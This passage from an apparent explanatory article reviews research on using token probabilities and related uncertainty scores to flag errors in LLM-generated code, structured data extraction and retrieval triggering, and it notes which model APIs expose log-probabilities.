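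Results for single datasets remove the second advantage and look quite different. On GPT-4o's RepoCod code, multi-sampling had a rescaled skill of 0.19, compared with at most 0.08 for probes trained on the other three datasets, 0.04 for token probability and 0.03 for self-reflection. On HumanEval+, self-reflection was far ahead with an AUROC of 0.94, though GPT-4o failed only 25 of those problems. No method was best on every dataset, and raw token probability was weak on all of them. For realistic code without labelled examples of the same kind, multi-sampling looks like the safest choice.

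### Whether a program works

Deciding whether to run a program requires only one score for the whole program, and token probabilities do better at this task. Bouchard and colleagues, whose Python results appeared earlier, also tested Java and SQL, a database query language. Their main proposal, functional entropy, adapts semantic entropy to code. The model writes ten more programs for the same task, and a second model judges which of them would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. The score is the entropy over the resulting groups.

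These are the ranges of AUROC across five Gemini and GPT-4o models:

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

The highest token entropy performed best among scores computed from a single output in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. This is consistent with the argument against averaging, since one wrong operator can break a program. Ordinary semantic entropy performed close to chance in nearly every case, because the entailment model put almost all programs into one group whether or not they behaved alike.

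Functional entropy takes more computation, although five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten. On Java, its advantage over the highest token entropy was small. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running tests wherever good ones exist. If the model writes the same bug in every sample, functional entropy is zero, just as semantic entropy is when the model repeats a misconception in every sample.

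### Highlights for programmers and other readers

A score that ranks lines well may not help the person reading them. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed completion by OpenAI's Codex and a ten-minute limit. Each programmer worked on one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens whose probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens likely to need editing.

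The edit highlights were based on repairs that nine other programmers had made to the same completions, with six programmers per task. A token was highlighted if at least four of the six had changed it. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of code, 205 characters for low probability and 203 for likely edits.

| Measure (mean) | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
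|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with low-probability highlights, but the gain over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hides part of the effect, since 44% of attempts with edit highlights ran out of time, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

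The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as "class", "if" and "return", or on a newly chosen variable name. Many continuations would work at these points, and CCP tries to remove this kind of uncertainty about wording from prose. The highlights also missed plain errors, including a function name that did not match the instructions. One participant called them "noise" and ignored them. Others appear from the logs to have ignored them too, since programmers changed 26% of the low-probability tokens with the highlights and 23% of the same tokens without them. For the edit highlights, the figures were 65% and 46%.

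This is good evidence that programmers benefit from knowing where the errors are, but much weaker evidence that a program could find them, because the edit highlights were close to an answer key for these three tasks. The highlights also carry a risk. In one task, changing only the highlighted token produced code that passed all the tests but failed in a rare case. Three of the nine programmers who had edit highlights for that task submitted this version, about the same share as in the other conditions, but they submitted it sooner.

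In interviews, participants generally disliked the idea of one uncertainty score for the whole completion because it would not help them find an error. They preferred shading to exact probabilities and wanted to know why a token was doubtful. Several did not know whether to delete a highlighted token, change it or add something next to it.

Later studies of other kinds of text also found that accurate marks are not enough. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 42 professional editors corrected machine translations with four kinds of highlight, including some based on model uncertainty. How much the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. The differences between human-made and automatic highlights were modest, so a more accurate detector might have changed little. In *U-Lens* (2026), people read long model answers and marked what seemed uncertain,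 but hesitated over how much text to mark. Readers who knew something about a subject looked for conflicts with what they knew. Those who knew little became unsure of everything, so they most need a reliable score but are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

### One field of a structured record

Companies use language models to turn invoices, claims and letters into records with named fields, often in JSON, a text format made of field names, values and punctuation. The fields define the spans in advance, which free text does not. A score for each field is also more useful than one score for the whole record. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) had GPT-5 extract up to 56 kinds of personal information. It got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the records were entirely correct. A reviewer with only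 a score for each record would reread many correct fields to find each wrong one.

Most tokens in a record are brackets, quotation marks and field names. Suppose these make up 32 of the 40 tokens in a record about Marta Velin, each with a probability of practically 1. Seven of the eight value tokens have a probability of 0.95, and the eighth, the year, has 0.20. The geometric mean is 0.95 over the whole record, 0.78 over the values and 0.20 for the year. If the year also had a probability of 0.95, the mean over the record would be only slightly higher, at 0.99, because the fixed tokens keep it close to 1. A record with more empty fields or longer field names has a higher mean even if its values are no more certain.

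In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured the effect with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, which gave JSON answers to questions about short passages. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 over the answer field and 0.64 over the whole output. Four fifths of the output was syntax and a second field with a longer explanation, so syntax alone may not account for the drop.

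The score should exclude field names and all quotation marks except the one that closes the value. The probability of that closing mark belongs in the score because the mark shows that the value has ended, as a space does for a word.

Software that enforces a format can also inflate token probabilities, because at each position it removes the tokens that the format forbids and rescales the rest. Suppose a currency field allows only "USD" and "EUR", and the model gives "unknown" 0.90, "USD" 0.08 and "EUR" 0.02. After rescaling, "USD" has a probability of 0.80. Alves and Vermeersch therefore ran the finished record through the model again without the restriction, which would give 0.08 here. *Native Association* (2026), which describes a system that reads details such as jersey numbers from images, does the same and reports that the second pass adds about 10% to the generation time. The unrestricted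 score is also low if the model merely preferred another format, such as "US dollars", so both numbers are worth keeping for a field with a few fixed options.

Field order matters for the same reason as the order of city and year in the gallery example. If a model is uncertain whether an invoice's country is Austria or Switzerland, whichever of the country and currency fields comes first gets the low score. A wrong country makes the currency wrong too, but a reviewer who checks only low scores would look at just one of the two fields. An explanation placed before a value would probably raise the value's score, as written reasoning does. Alves and Vermeersch's format avoids this by putting the answer before the explanation.

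### How well field scores work

Alves and Vermeersch also measured what share of answers a company could accept without review while meeting a target accuracy among the accepted answers. With the token score, it could accept 71.8% of answers at a 90% target, but only 15.4% at 95%. With a hidden-state probe, it could accept 85.5% and 62.1%, respectively. On six question-answering datasets that the probe had not seen in training, the shares at the 90% target were only 1.5% with the token score and 39.1% with the probe. A score with an AUROC of 0.80 can therefore be nearly useless for automation with a strict accuracy target, because some errors have very high token probabilities.

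Token probabilities were even weaker on real invoices. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) used GPT-4o to extract fields, and the model got 26% of them wrong. For telling correct fields from wrong ones, the average log-probability of the value tokens had an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.692 for the model's stated confidence and 0.744 for agreement among five samples. Kumar attributes this to many errors starting in the document. If a scan is hard to read, a model can misread a digit and still give the wrong digit a high probability.

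A classifier trained on several statistics of the token probabilities and entropies, including the minimum, reached an AUROC of 0.880. Signals from separate text-recognition software reached 0.896 without any token probabilities, and all signals together reached 0.928. With only 267 fields in the test set, these AUROCs have a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, so the gap between 0.880 and 0.896 is too small to support Kumar's conclusion that text recognition is the better signal. The gap between 0.880 and the average's 0.705 is large, so the token probabilities held much more information than their average did, at least when labelled fields were available.

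Goh and Mueller check a record and its fields for errors by combining the results of five calls to a second model, without using token probabilities. Across models and datasets, this found faulty records better than the whole record's average log-probability, whose performance varied widely. Fixed tokens weaken that average, so the comparison provides little evidence about token scores for single fields. Both researchers work for Cleanlab, which offers the method.

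A method that only predicts how much a model's answers vary needs no labels. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, studied models that match a table cell, such as a place name, to the right entry in the database Wikidata. During training, each model answers every question ten times, and a regression learns to predict the entropy of those answers from a single run. Its inputs are the probability of the most likely token and the entropy at each token position, including positions in the prompt's closing instructions as well as in the answer. Bono and colleagues report that the predictions detect low-accuracy answers very well, with a fraction of the computation that repeated runs require.

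They also counted the errors that no such score can detect. Gemma 2 9B gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs for 10% of the cells, which was more than half of the cells it never got right. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 1% of the cells, so the share of undetectable errors depends heavily on the model.

### Retrieval triggered by a doubtful token

A low token probability can also start an automatic search. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced this use with a method called FLARE:

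1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token in it has a probability above a threshold, the sentence stays.
3. If any token falls below the threshold, the program uses the draft to search a collection of documents.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the retrieved text in its prompt.

With a threshold of 0.4, the draft "Marta Velin was born in 1931 in Graz" would trigger a search because "1931" has a probability of 0.20. The trigger uses the lowest token probability in the sentence, so unusual wording can also set off a search, and the method misses false statements in which every token is probable.

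Later methods tried to separate these cases. DRAGIN, as *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) describes it, ignores very common words and combines token probability with attention. Instead of using token probabilities, other methods check whether the model's internal states, or its answers in several languages, agree. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies the underlying problem as token entropy being high both when the model lacks knowledge and when it can choose freely between continuations, although only missing knowledge calls for a search. Grouping samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does, helps but takes five to ten times as much computation.

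A system can also wait until the model has finished its answer before deciding whether to search. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) lets the model answer a question from memory and searches only if the average negative log-probability of the whole answer is too high. Accuracy without a search fell steadily as this score rose. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that general uncertainty scores did better than purpose-built retrieval methods on questions that need one fact and about as well on questions that need several, with fewer searches and model calls. Finding the doubtful token therefore seems to add little for short answers. FLARE's approach makes more sense for long texts, where each sentence may need a different document.

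*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a search can add uncertainty by returning irrelevant or conflicting documents, and that standard uncertainty scores may not rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer. A program that stops searching once the token probabilities are high could therefore stop even though the evidence it found contradicts its answer.

### Which models return token probabilities

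Anyone who runs an open model can read the whole distribution at every position. Access to token probabilities from commercial models is patchy and has changed between versions. OpenAI's reference documentation lists an option that adds log-probabilities to the output text, but it does not always work. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to "none", but had trouble with the same request to GPT-5.4-mini. Another forum user reported empty log-probability results from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 whenever the software enforced a JSON format, where scores for individual fields would be useful.

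Goh and Mueller report that Anthropic's models return no token probabilities, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro returned none at the time of their tests. Reasoning models can return them, since Goh and Mueller obtained them from Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on. These models all have newer successors, so an engineer has to test the exact model and settings before building on token probabilities.

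If a provider doesn't return token probabilities, a user can still estimate confidence by running a second model on the finished text. Gros and Devanbu's probes did this for GPT-4o's code. The smaller probe used a model with only half a billion parameters, which could run on the user's own machine. However, it needed labelled repairs to train on, and it lost most of its skill on code unlike its training examples.
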